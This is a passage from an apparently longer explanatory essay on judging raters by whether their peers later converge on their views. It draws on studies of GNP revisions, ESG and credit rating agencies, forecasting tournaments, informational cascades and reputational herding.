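Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, used this distinction to study official estimates of American gross national product. If an early estimate is the final figure plus a measurement error (noise), the revision is correlated with the early estimate. If the early estimate is the best forecast from the data available, the revision reflects only new information (news), so no one could have predicted it from what was known at the time.

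Later estimates should also be more spread out than early ones if revisions are news, since a good forecast varies less than the thing it forecasts, but less spread out if revisions are noise. In the housing example, the variance of the peer's scores falls from 11 to 10 if the peer reports raw readings, and rises from about 7.4 to 8.1 if the peer allows for the typical house. Anyone with two rounds of scores can check this without knowing any true scores, as long as the houses themselves haven't become more or less alike.

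The estimates of national product looked like news. The standard deviation of growth in current dollars rose from 4.0% in the first estimate, made about two weeks before the quarter ended, to 5.7% in the final one, and revisions had no significant correlation with earlier estimates. The sample covered only 28 quarters, so a weak correlation could have gone undetected. Mankiw and Shapiro contrasted these estimates with early figures for the money supply, which behaved more like noise. They suggested that the statisticians who estimated national product used their judgement to adjust the numbers, while the Federal Reserve may have been reluctant to do so because it both measured and controlled the money supply.

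Many forecasters fail this kind of test in a different way. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether successive revisions were correlated, which they should not be if each forecast already uses all the available information. In forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, he found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests, meaning that an upward revision tended to precede another upward revision. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 adjustments and also concluded that forecasters were slow to process news. They thought forecasters might dislike how inconsistent a large, sudden change makes them look, and might also drift toward a consensus.

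Slow peers have the opposite effect on Felix's slope. Suppose the evidence justifies raising a house's score from the usual 40 to 60, but Owen gives it 50 now and 60 next year. Because 50 is above average, Felix's random score will usually be below it, so Owen tends to move away from him and Felix's slope is negative. An honest rater with little knowledge could have a positive slope among erratic peers and a negative one among slow peers.

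Economists have another test for judgements that are probabilities. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in someone's probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%. For a person who updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the paper's example, someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the probability of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 3/16 to 0.

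This test is closely related to the random-rater trap. Suppose a forecaster goes from 80% to 70%. The movement is 0.01 and uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.21, so movement minus the fall in uncertainty is 0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.06. For a rater who answers 50% to every question, the gap from the forecaster's initial 80% is −0.3. The forecaster's move is −0.1, so the product of the gap and the move is 0.03, half of the excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin's formula for excess movement shows that the product is always half of the excess. A group of forecasters who move too much will therefore give a positive slope to a rater who always answers 50%.

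Augenblick and Rabin found excess movement of this kind among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters moved 20% too much. If we count each revision and force the line through the origin, a rater who always said 50% would have had a positive slope against these forecasters. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others too, so it matters which peers a rater has.

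Other groups are further from the ideal. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the same test to a national survey of wage expectations and found that movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Simulations in the paper suggested measurement error alone was unlikely to explain this. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A single correction to everyone's slope is therefore unlikely to work if some raters' peers received much better evidence than others'.

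The test of movement is harder to use on scores like Marta's. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people report only an expected value, any series of changes could be rational, because the possible outcomes may be very far apart. We would also need to know how uncertain the peers thought they were, which few rating agencies publish.

### Peers who learn only from the rater

Now suppose Owen never visits the house again, and his only new information is Marta's report. He will reasonably give more weight to whichever of them he thinks is more accurate. The precision of a judgement is 1 divided by its error variance. If Owen credits Marta with precision *a* and himself with precision *b*, his best combined score is

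(*a* × Marta's score + *b* × his own score) / (*a* + *b*),

so he closes *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the gap. His actual move from 40 to 55, half of the way to her 70, is what we would expect if he thought they were equally accurate. If he put her error variance at 25 and his own at 100, *a* would be 0.04 and *b* would be 0.01. He would close 0.8 of the gap and end at 64.

This formula doesn't include Marta's true error variance, so Owen would move just as far toward her rating if she had guessed, as long as he trusted her. The slope now measures her reputation with him, which may come from accuracy, but also from fame, confidence or a job at a large firm.

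If Owen is right about both their error variances, the share becomes *U* / (*V* + *U*). This is the formula for independent learning with *k* = 1, and it ranks raters by accuracy. But it does so only because the peers already know who is accurate, so we could ask them instead. When peers learn partly from the world and partly from one another, the slope mixes accuracy with reputation, and B could rank above A if enough peers copy B.

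### Testing the conditions on sustainability ratings

Later convergence tracks accuracy only when the raters judge the same quantity, the item stays the same, the raters' errors are independent, and new evidence arrives. Sustainability (ESG) ratings are a good example of how hard these conditions are to meet, because several agencies repeatedly rate the same companies.

Suppose an agency measures everything it covers perfectly, but includes working conditions, which its peers leave out. If including them changes its ratings by an amount with variance 4, unrelated to anything the peers measure, the agency gets a slope of 1/6 and a distance of 5, the same as B. The score therefore doesn't show whether an agency differs from its peers because it accurately measures something extra or because it makes errors.

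In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators from six agencies into 64 categories and compared the ratings of 924 companies. Only ten categories, including water, energy and product safety, had indicators from all six agencies. One agency, KLD, gave the most weight to climate risk management, product safety and pay, while another, Moody's, gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

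Comparing the agencies one category at a time would remove much of this problem, but more than half of the divergence comes from how they measure the same category. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. The average correlation between agencies was 0.36 for water. It was only 0.59 for whether the same person is both chair and chief executive, which anyone can look up. On lobbying, the scores of Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated. If each agency keeps its own method, new evidence may never make their scores converge.

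One result in the study fits the model of a true score plus error better. Agencies agreed more on the environmental rating as a whole, at 0.53, than on water or energy, as they would if random errors partly cancelled out. But an agency's overall view of a company explained 15% of the variation in category scores, so the 64 categories provide fewer than 64 independent tests of an agency.

Chatterji, Durand and colleagues (2016), in *Do ratings of firms converge?*, compared six agencies' ratings of firms' social responsibility and found little agreement. By convergence they mean agreement at one time, not movement toward one another. Adjusting for the agencies' stated differences in how they defined social responsibility did not systematically increase the correlations between ratings. They concluded that all or almost all of the ratings had low validity.

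Azarmsa and Shapiro, in *The Market for ESG Ratings*, are less worried about disagreement. In their model of two agencies and two categories, investors learn most when each agency specialises in a different category, which is also when the ratings disagree most. They think some of the 38% of divergence that comes from scope may reflect useful specialisation. They don't defend disagreement that comes from poor data or noisy measurement, so their argument is compatible with much of what Chatterji and colleagues found. But it is a strong reason not to rank agencies by whether others later converge on their overall ratings, since an agency could rise in the ranking by covering the same things as everyone else. It would be more reasonable to compare agencies within a category that several of them cover.

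Independent errors are also hard to guarantee. If B takes its figures from the same database as the peers' new evidence, and the product of the two errors averages 2, B's slope doubles to 0.5 × (2 + 2) / 6 = 1/3, the same as A's. A shared bias can also distort the distance. If the later panel scores every house 2 points too high and B has the same bias, in addition to its error variance of 4, A's distance is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B's is 4 + 1 = 5, although A is much more accurate. Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, raise the same problem for volatility forecasts, where the usual stand-in for the truth is probably biased.

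Berg, Koelbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, treat each rating as the company's true performance plus an independent error, which is the model used here for A and B. They call this a strong assumption and think it is most likely to fail because agencies use similar data or fill in missing figures by the same method. To test it, they used other agencies' ratings to correct for the noise in each one, and checked whether different sets of agencies gave the same answer. Most agencies passed in most of the tests on share returns, but Moody's usually failed, and they suspect that its errors are correlated with those of other agencies. The test can't show which assumption has failed, and it would miss a mistake that affected all the agencies in the same way.

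They also estimated the noise in each agency's ratings from how much it weakened the relation between those ratings and share returns. Noise made up between 23.7% and 98.5% of the variation in an agency's scores. If these figures are right, the error variance is about 0.3 times the variance of true performance for the best agency and about 66 times for the worst. Even a rough measure of later convergence should be able to tell those two apart, if the other conditions hold.

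The item doesn't strictly have to stay the same. If companies improve or decline for reasons unrelated to anyone's rating, the changes make both scores noisier but don't favour any rater on average. Changes caused by a rating are a problem, though. If a company cleans up its factories because an agency gave it a low score, the other agencies will later have good reason to score it higher, which will make the first agency's accurate score look wrong.

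Serafeim and Yoon (2022), in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, found that the average of several agencies' ratings predicted whether later news about a company's conduct would be good or bad. The average was less predictive for companies on which the agencies disagreed widely, and these companies count most toward the slope. Some agencies' ratings of these companies may have been more accurate than the average, or none of the agencies may have known much about them.

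## Tests in fields where the truth was later known

Sustainability ratings can't show whether peers come round to the better raters, because nobody can say which agencies were right. In some other fields, we know both how the raters disagreed and what turned out to be true. Psychologists ask people factual questions, forecasters in tournaments predict events that later happen or don't, and companies with credit ratings either pay their debts or default.

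### Who gives way in a group

In a Delphi panel, experts answer a question anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, usually over several rounds. According to the "theory of errors", the panel's average might improve because the experts who know most tend to keep their first estimates, while those who know least tend to change theirs.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and two experts say 110 and 160, so their average is 135. If the better expert moves a tenth of the way to the average and the worse one moves halfway, they end at 112.5 and 147.5, and the average improves to 130. If the better expert moves halfway and the worse one moves a tenth of the way, they end at 122.5 and 157.5, and the average worsens to 140. The average shifts toward whichever expert moves less, so later convergence toward an expert is a sign of accuracy here only if accurate people move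 less than others do.

Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The Impact of Task Characteristics on the Performance of Structured Group Forecasting Techniques*, found that the panellists whose first forecasts were most accurate changed them less in later rounds than the others did. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same pattern in online groups of 40 people who estimated quantities, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could then revise their own. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group's average was more likely to get worse, because that person's answer had so much influence whether or not it was good.

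Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used data from earlier experiments to estimate how much weight each person gave to other people's answers. They then kept only those who had resisted influence. The estimates of these subgroups were much better than those of the whole group. Choosing people by their stated confidence brought no improvement.

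Raters do not always converge on the truth, however. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let 144 students see one another's answers to factual questions. The answers became more alike, giving a score based on later convergence plenty to count, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

These experiments come close to testing later convergence, since they record how people revise their answers after a disagreement. But the participants have seen other people's answers and get no other new evidence, so most of their revisions are copying. The results suggest that copying can favour accurate people when they are harder to sway, which is different from peers finding out for themselves that someone was right.

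Holding firm is a weaker sign of accuracy when news keeps arriving. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) studied 515 people who had individually forecast geopolitical and economic events for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. They randomly split each person's questions in half and compared behaviour on one half with accuracy on the other. People who revised in small steps were more accurate (a correlation of 0.45), and so were people who revised often (0.32). Re-entering the same forecast had almost no relation to accuracy (0.03).

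### Distance from the crowd's forecast

The same tournament has provided much of the evidence on scoring forecasters against one another before anyone knows the outcomes. The usual method is a proxy score, a Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a talk by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, illustrated a variant with the question of when one of them would finish his dissertation. He gave himself a 15% chance of finishing before the end of 2022, while an imaginary crowd of experts gave him 25%. The squared distance between the two forecasts is (0.15 − 0.25)² = 0.01.

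Their variant is the Brier score the crowd expects him to get. If he finishes in time, the score is (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225, and if he doesn't, it is 0.15² = 0.0225. Weighting these by the crowd's probabilities gives 0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.1975. (The talk adds up the errors for both answers, as Brier did, which doubles the figure to 0.395.) The 0.1975 is the sum of the squared distance, 0.01, and 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75), which measures the crowd's uncertainty and is the same for everyone. The two versions therefore rank people identically if they all answer the same questions and are compared with the same crowd.

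Witkowski and co-authors, who introduced proxy scores in 2017, compared forecasters in pairs. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that the one with the better proxy score on 30 questions was also more accurate on a separate set of questions about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Himmelstein and colleagues paid online participants to forecast the same events five times, about three weeks apart. The events included the 2020 American presidential election, the price of Bitcoin and the number of new COVID-19 cases. Among the 175 people who took part every time, the correlation between expected and actual Brier scores was 0.66 across 11 questions. That figure is inflated, because one wild forecast can put someone far from both the crowd and the truth. The researchers therefore split the questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways, and checked whether expected scores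 on one group predicted accuracy on the other. The average correlation was 0.43, which Atanasov and Himmelstein also report. Expected scores on the first group predicted accuracy on the second almost as well as actual scores did.

Atanasov and Himmelstein's larger sample gives a more precise comparison. The forecasters revised their forecasts on an average of 43 questions each, split about evenly between the two halves of the data. The table shows how strongly several measures from one half correlated with accuracy on the other. For traits such as test results, which don't depend on the questions, it gives the overall correlation with accuracy.

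| Measure | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Actual accuracy on the other questions | 0.74 |
| Distance from the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Distance from the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Size of revisions | 0.45 |
| Tests of reasoning ability | 0.27 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.60 means that in a random pair of forecasters, the one closer to the crowd is also the more accurate about 70% of the time. Actual accuracy on other questions would identify the better forecaster about 77% of the time. Distance from the crowd is a surprisingly good substitute for measured accuracy in this setting, and much better than asking people how expert they are.

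The result depends on the crowd forecasting well. These forecasters knew the organisers would score them against real events, and they saw how they were doing on a leaderboard, so they had a reason to forecast accurately. Raters whose judgments are never checked against an outcome may lack that reason.

Like other measures of agreement, a proxy score penalises anyone who knows better than the crowd. Himmelstein and colleagues found that the expected score was better at identifying poor forecasters than at telling good ones apart. The person with the best expected score was about as accurate as the average forecast of a much larger group, so using the score could save the cost of recruiting a crowd. But choosing top scorers did not make the crowd's forecasts more accurate.

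The same problem appears faintly in Atanasov and Himmelstein's data. When they combined several measures to predict accuracy, they found that people whose first forecasts were bolder (closer to 0% or 100%) tended to be more accurate, after allowing for distance from the crowd. This suggests that some accurate forecasters were losing points for being rightly more confident than everyone else. The researchers had already moved the crowd's average away from 50%, a common adjustment when combining forecasts, and they think that moving it further might have removed the advantage of boldness.

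None of this tests later convergence, because the researchers compared each forecast with the crowd's view on the same day. Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that the definition of a proxy score doesn't require the dates to match. They suggest that a consensus from another date might work better, but they didn't try one. Scoring people's first forecasts against the crowd's later ones would measure the distance to the later panel.

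The tournament's records would be enough for such a test, but the result would probably be too encouraging. The day before an election, the crowd has read the last polls, and the day before a deadline it can often see whether a treaty will be signed in time. Being close to the crowd's late forecast is then nearly the same as being close to the outcome. A panel that resurveys an old house, or reconsiders whether an AI system's risk is acceptable, may never have such clear evidence. A fairer test would rank forecasters using only forecasts made well before the event, while the crowd was still uncertain, and would use the outcome only to check that ranking.

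### An agency that counts its followers

Egan-Jones, a credit rating agency founded in the 1990s, already publishes a score for itself based on whether other agencies later come round to its ratings. Most large agencies, including S&P, Moody's and Fitch, are paid by the companies they rate. Egan-Jones is much smaller, is paid by investors and relies on public information. *Accounting Quality and Credit Ratings' Ability to Predict Default* (Chin, 2015) reports that it had five credit analysts, while S&P had nearly 1,700 analysts and supervisors and received private information from companies' managers.

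Egan-Jones' *Methodology Used For Calculating Hits and Misses* counts a hit when another agency moves its rating of a company closer to Egan-Jones' rating, and a miss when it moves further away. For example, if Egan-Jones rates a company BB and another agency lowers its rating one step from BBB to BBB−, that is a hit. If the other agency moves in both directions within a year, the two moves cancel out, and a withdrawn rating counts as neither. The yearly figures from 2001 to 2019 add up to 6,182 hits and 353 misses, or 95% hits. Egan-Jones' *Our Credit Ratings and Research Services* tells customers that the agency's "accuracy has been proven by our record of Hits and Misses".

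The record is some evidence that Egan-Jones knew things early, because it did a good deal better than an agency could without looking at any company. An agency that rated every company CCC would get a hit for almost every downgrade by its peers and a miss for almost every upgrade, so it would score about 75% in a year when three quarters of the changes were downgrades.

But the rule leaves out cases where the peer doesn't move. Suppose Egan-Jones disagrees with S&P about 100 companies, and over the next year S&P moves toward it on 19, moves away on one and leaves the other 80 ratings alone. Egan-Jones scores 95%, even though S&P didn't change its rating on four out of five companies. The rule also ignores how large the gaps are and how much of them the peers close. And if a peer moves away from Egan-Jones's rating after Egan-Jones has warned that it might, that doesn't count as a miss.

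The rule also doesn't count movement by Egan-Jones itself, so it can't show whether the influence runs both ways. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, tested this using rating changes from July 1997 to December 2007. They used Granger causality, a test of whether one agency's past changes help predict another's. Egan-Jones leads if its changes help predict S&P's but not the reverse. They also estimated how much a change by one agency raised the probability of a similar change by another in each of the following months.

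Beaver, Shakespeare and Soliman, using data up to June 2002, found that Egan-Jones's rating changes led those of the large agencies. Berwart and his co-authors later found that each side had come to lead the other on downgrades. A downgrade by Egan-Jones made downgrades by the large agencies more likely for up to six months, and a downgrade by the large agencies made one by Egan-Jones more likely for up to four months. Egan-Jones still led on upgrades, by up to six months.

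The hit rate didn't reflect this change. It stayed between 95% and 97% every year from 2001 to 2007 because peers still moved toward Egan-Jones when they changed their ratings. Egan-Jones was now also moving after them, but the agency's rule doesn't count its own moves. A measure like the component share, which is based on how far each side moves toward the other, would have been better suited to detecting the change.

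Berwart and colleagues think that new regulation and public criticism made the large agencies quicker. Those agencies had still given Enron and WorldCom respectable ratings days before the two companies filed for bankruptcy amid scandals. When the researchers searched the data for breaks without assuming a date, they found them at different times for different pairs of agencies, but always after changes in the rules. If this explanation is right, Egan-Jones lost part of its lead because its peers improved, and it may not have become any worse itself.

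They also considered outlooks and watch lists, which agencies use to warn that a rating may soon change. When a large agency changed its outlook on a company, Egan-Jones became more likely to change its rating. This might be because both had seen the same news, but it shows how an agency could collect hits without any knowledge of its own. If S&P publishes a negative outlook, a rival can lower its own rating the next day and wait for the downgrade S&P has said might come. Scoring agencies by later convergence therefore requires a record of peers' warnings as well as their ratings.

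### Which agency predicted defaults better

Defaults give an independent check on Egan-Jones's claim. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with each of the large agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. So neither how an agency was paid nor whether it was first determined how accurate it was.

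Klement, who writes a newsletter on investing, reproduced the comparison of Egan-Jones with S&P as a pair of curves. To draw each curve, we choose a rating, treat every company at or below it as a predicted default, and calculate the share of actual defaulters we caught and the share of sound companies we wrongly flagged. We repeat this for every rating on the scale. S&P's curve was above and to the left of Egan-Jones's over both one year and three years, so S&P caught more of the defaulters for any given rate of false alarms.

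Chin reached the opposite conclusion. He used ratings from 1999 to 2012 for 1,332 companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated, 148 of which defaulted. He calculated each agency's accuracy ratio, which S&P reports for itself as the Gini ratio, for defaults at several horizons up to three years ahead. Egan-Jones had the higher ratio at every horizon, although the difference was less clear statistically at the longer ones. Its advantage was greater among companies with weak credit, where ratings matter most.

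His study comes closer than Qin and Zhou's to testing what a gap between two raters means. The agencies gave identical ratings about 30% of the time and were within one step of each other in 70% of cases. The difference between Egan-Jones's rating and S&P's helped predict default at every horizon. By contrast, adding S&P's ratings to Egan-Jones's didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. In these data, then, Egan-Jones's disagreements with S&P were worth taking into account whether or not S&P later came round.

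The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. Default is rare, and Chin had only about 100 usable defaults for most horizons, so a few companies could affect the comparison. Like Berwart and his co-authors, he also got his Egan-Jones ratings from the agency, though this alone is no reason to think the ratings were wrong. The choice of measure may also matter. *On Comparing the Accuracy of Default Predictions in the Rating Industry* followed 1,927 borrowers in 54 countries, all rated by both Moody's and S&P at the end of 1998, through 2002. Neither agency did better on every reasonable way of scoring the forecasts. Since even outcomes can't always show which of two raters is more accurate, a score that doesn't use them can't be expected to always do so.

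Other evidence is also mixed. Huang, Kraft and Wang found in *Credit Rating Agencies and Accounting Fraud Detection* that negative rating actions by S&P helped to predict accounting fraud, even after allowing for standard statistical warning signs and other market participants' behaviour. Actions by Egan-Jones were less informative and added nothing to what S&P and the other participants already provided. Access to companies' managers may have helped S&P.

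Share prices don't settle the question either. Berwart and colleagues found that prices fell most after downgrades by Egan-Jones, while Qin and Zhou found stronger market reactions to rating changes by agencies that the rated companies pay. A price reaction shows what investors believed about a rating, and they may have trusted an agency because of its reputation.

### When the leader is the less accurate rater

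If Qin and Zhou are right, S&P often came round to the ratings of an agency less accurate than itself. This can happen when the agency that moves first changes its ratings too readily. Qin and Zhou found that Egan-Jones was more likely than S&P to reverse its own rating changes, and so did Chin. Chin warns that changing a rating first doesn't by itself show accuracy, because the first mover may also make changes that are unnecessary or too large.

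Suppose a quick agency downgrades 100 companies by one step, and 60 of them deserve it. A slow agency downgrades those 60 three months later. After six months, the quick agency realises the other 40 downgrades were mistakes and reverses them. The slow agency never moved on those 40, so they don't count as misses, and the quick agency has a perfect record of 60 hits. But its ratings were wrong for 40 × 6 = 240 company-months, compared with 60 × 3 = 180 for the slow agency. Someone who wants to know how risky a company is today would therefore do better with the slow agency, though someone who needs early warnings might still prefer the quick one.

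By the time S&P changes its rating, it can use whatever Egan-Jones has made public as well as its own information from the company. The followers among Wang's stock analysts have the same advantage. To find out which agency knew more at the start, we have to compare their ratings on the day they disagreed, not Egan-Jones's early rating with S&P's later one.

All of this is consistent with the algebra for peers who learn independently, in which rater B had a positive slope despite being less accurate than the peer. S&P should therefore sometimes come round to Egan-Jones even if S&P is the better agency. The hit rate can't prove that Egan-Jones is accurate, but later convergence may still be useful even though Egan-Jones led a more accurate peer.

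A better test would compare several agencies against the same peer. We could measure how far S&P later moved toward Egan-Jones, Moody's and Fitch, and check whether this ranks the three in the same order as their records on defaults. Berwart and colleagues examined only pairs that included Egan-Jones, so their results don't provide this comparison. Qin and Zhou's results suggest that Egan-Jones should do at least as well as Fitch. But two rankings of three agencies would match by chance one time in six, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence. The forecasting tournaments would suit this test much better, because hundreds of people answered overlapping sets of questions.

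## What happens when peers copy one another

Credit rating agencies publish their ratings, so each can read its rivals' opinions before changing its own. The peers of raters A and B could not do this. A's error variance was 1 and B's was 4, and A scored better on both the gap-closing slope and the distance to the later panel. If the peers can read B's reports, enough copying will reverse that result.

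### How much copying it takes

Suppose the peers see B's judgements but not A's. When they judge a house again, they average B's score with the score they would otherwise have given, giving B's score a weight of *c* (the copying weight) and their own a weight of 1 − *c*. If a peer would have said 50, B said 70 and the copying weight is 0.6, the peer's new score is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62.

The peer's later score now contains a share *c* of B's error. When we compare it with B's first judgement, that share cancels out:

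B's distance = (1 − *c*)² (*V*<sub>B</sub> + *W*).

Nothing cancels for A, whose distance also picks up part of B's error:

A's distance = *V*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *c*)² *W* + *c*² *V*<sub>B</sub>.

Here *W* is the error variance that the peers' later scores would have had without copying, which was 1 in the example.

| Copying weight | A's distance | B's distance | A's slope | B's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
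| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Setting the two distances equal shows that B overtakes A once *c* exceeds (1 − *V*<sub>A</sub>/*V*<sub>B</sub>) / 2, which is 0.375 here. This threshold is never above 0.5, because *V*<sub>A</sub>/*V*<sub>B</sub> can't be negative, so at a copying weight of 0.5 or more B beats A however inaccurate B is. If B's error variance were 400, for example, the distances at 0.5 would be 100.25 for B and 101.25 for A. With B's original error variance, a copying weight of 0.6 gives B a distance of 0.8, which is better than the 1 that a perfect rater would get from peers who copied nobody.

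B overtakes A slightly earlier on the slope, at a copying weight of 1/3. The peers close a share *c* of their gap with B by copying and a sixth of the rest by learning, so B's slope is *c* + (1 − *c*)/6. A's slope also rises, to (1 + *c*)/3, although nobody copies A. When the peers adopt part of B's judgement, they give up part of their own first error, which was also part of their gap with A. A rising slope therefore doesn't show that the peers are paying attention to the rater.

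The slope has one advantage over the distance. If A made no errors, A would stay ahead of B on the slope at any copying weight below 1, but would fall behind on the distance from 0.5.

A little copying can be sensible. A peer whose own later error variance is 1, and who knows that B's is 4, minimizes its errors with a copying weight of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. At that weight, A is still ahead on both scores. To choose a weight of 0.6, the peers would have to believe that B's error variance was about 0.67, a sixth of its true value. So in this example the ranking goes wrong only if the peers badly overestimate B's accuracy or have some other reason to agree with B.

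### Cascades

People can also copy too much without overestimating anyone. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the same paper. The referee can't judge the paper's quality perfectly, so leaning toward rejection is reasonable. A third referee who hears of both rejections has even more reason to reject it. An informational cascade begins when someone's best choice is to follow earlier decisions whatever their own evidence suggests.

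Suppose inspectors examine a bridge one after another, and each announces only "sound" or "cracked". Beforehand, the bridge is equally likely to be sound or cracked, and each inspector's own evidence is right 70% of the time. The bridge is in fact cracked.

The first inspector's evidence misleads her and she says "sound". The second finds signs of a crack. His evidence and hers cancel out, so he tosses a coin and happens to say "sound" as well. The third also finds signs of a crack, but he doesn't know that the second tossed a coin. He reasons that the first inspector must have seen evidence that the bridge was sound, and that the second probably did too. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the bridge is sound is now 57%, so he says "sound". The fourth learns nothing from him, because he would have said the same whatever he had found. She is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone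 after her.

The formulas in the 1992 paper give a probability of about 25% that such a sequence settles on the wrong answer, while an inspector working alone would be wrong 30% of the time. A hundred inspectors in a row are only slightly better than one, though the majority would almost certainly be right if they pooled their evidence. The improvement is even smaller when the evidence is weaker. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) calculate that if each person's evidence is right 55% of the time, the cascade is wrong 43.4% of the time, compared with 45% for someone who relies only on their own evidence.

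Suppose somebody had recorded each inspector's private opinion before they heard anyone else's. Most would have thought the bridge was cracked, and all of those inspectors would later have come round to the first inspector's view. She would get a nearly perfect score for later convergence even though she was wrong. Without that record, the score could not be calculated, because nobody dissented in public.

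Cascades are fragile, however. The third inspector was only 57% confident, so an inspector with somewhat better equipment, right 80% of the time, would trust her own evidence of a crack and say so, giving everyone after her new evidence to consider. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why fashions can change suddenly. Peers may likewise all agree with B for a while and then abandon B together, so the ranking of raters can depend heavily on when we collect the second set of judgements.

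The example also depends on the inspectors giving coarse verdicts and no reasons. If they had announced probabilities, the second would have said 50%, and the third could have worked out that the second had seen signs of a crack. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), contrasts the basic model with one in which everyone can see everyone else's evidence and people eventually settle on the right answer. Raters who publish their photographs and measurements are thus less likely to start a wrong cascade than those who publish only a grade. Their peers' later agreement would be better informed, though still not independent of them.

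Professionals do copy one another's mistakes. The survey cites field experiments in which traders from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own evidence. It also cites a study of patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

### Being wrong alone

In a cascade, everyone is trying to get the answer right. Raters may also copy because they care about how competent they look. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may rationally imitate other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own, even though this is bad for everyone else.

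*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) describes a model in which good managers tend to see the same evidence, "a piece of the same truth", while the others see unrelated noise. If two managers disagree, at least one of them is probably not very good. If both make the same mistake, they may both have been good and unlucky.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of all bridge inspectors are good and half are bad, and nobody knows which are which, including the inspectors. Good inspectors all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while each bad inspector might as well be tossing a coin. Two inspectors report in turn, and their employers later find out the true state of the bridge. If the employers assume that both reported honestly, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities that the second inspector is good:

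| | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Second inspector was right | 65% | 53% |
| Second inspector was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Suppose the first inspector has said "sound" and the second has found signs of a crack. The second thinks the bridge is equally likely to be sound or cracked, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. He can expect employers to put the probability that he is good at 33% on average if he reports the crack, and at 56% if he says "sound". If he agrees with the first inspector, employers who understand his incentives will learn nothing about him and won't find out about the crack.

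The second inspector has slightly more reason to copy if nobody ever finds out whether the bridge was cracked. His employers can then judge him only by whether he agreed with the first inspector, and they think there is a 60% chance that he is good if he agreed and a 33% chance if he didn't. He gains 27 percentage points by copying, compared with 22 when the truth comes out. Raters whose judgements nobody can check may therefore have more reason to copy than credit agencies or weather forecasters do, though this depends on what their employers believe about them.

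Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding required good managers to make related errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this is true only in special cases of the model, such as when the two outcomes are equally likely beforehand. Suppose instead that 60% of bridges are sound and that inspectors make unrelated errors. If the first inspector says "sound" and the second has equally good evidence of a crack, the second still thinks the bridge is 60% likely to be sound. He expects to look better by saying "sound", because that is more likely to turn out right. With a long enough series of inspectors, herding becomes certain in this model whatever the starting odds. So we can't rule out reputational herding just because raters use different methods.

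### Mortgage securities after the subprime crisis

Both theories suggest that raters with weak reputations will follow those with strong ones. Lugo, Croce and Faff (2014), in *Herding Behavior and Rating Convergence among Credit Rating Agencies*, tested this on securities backed by American home loans, mostly to borrowers with poor credit. The sellers divided each pool of loans into slices, called tranches. If borrowers stopped paying, the owners of the lowest tranche took losses first, followed by the owners of the next one up.

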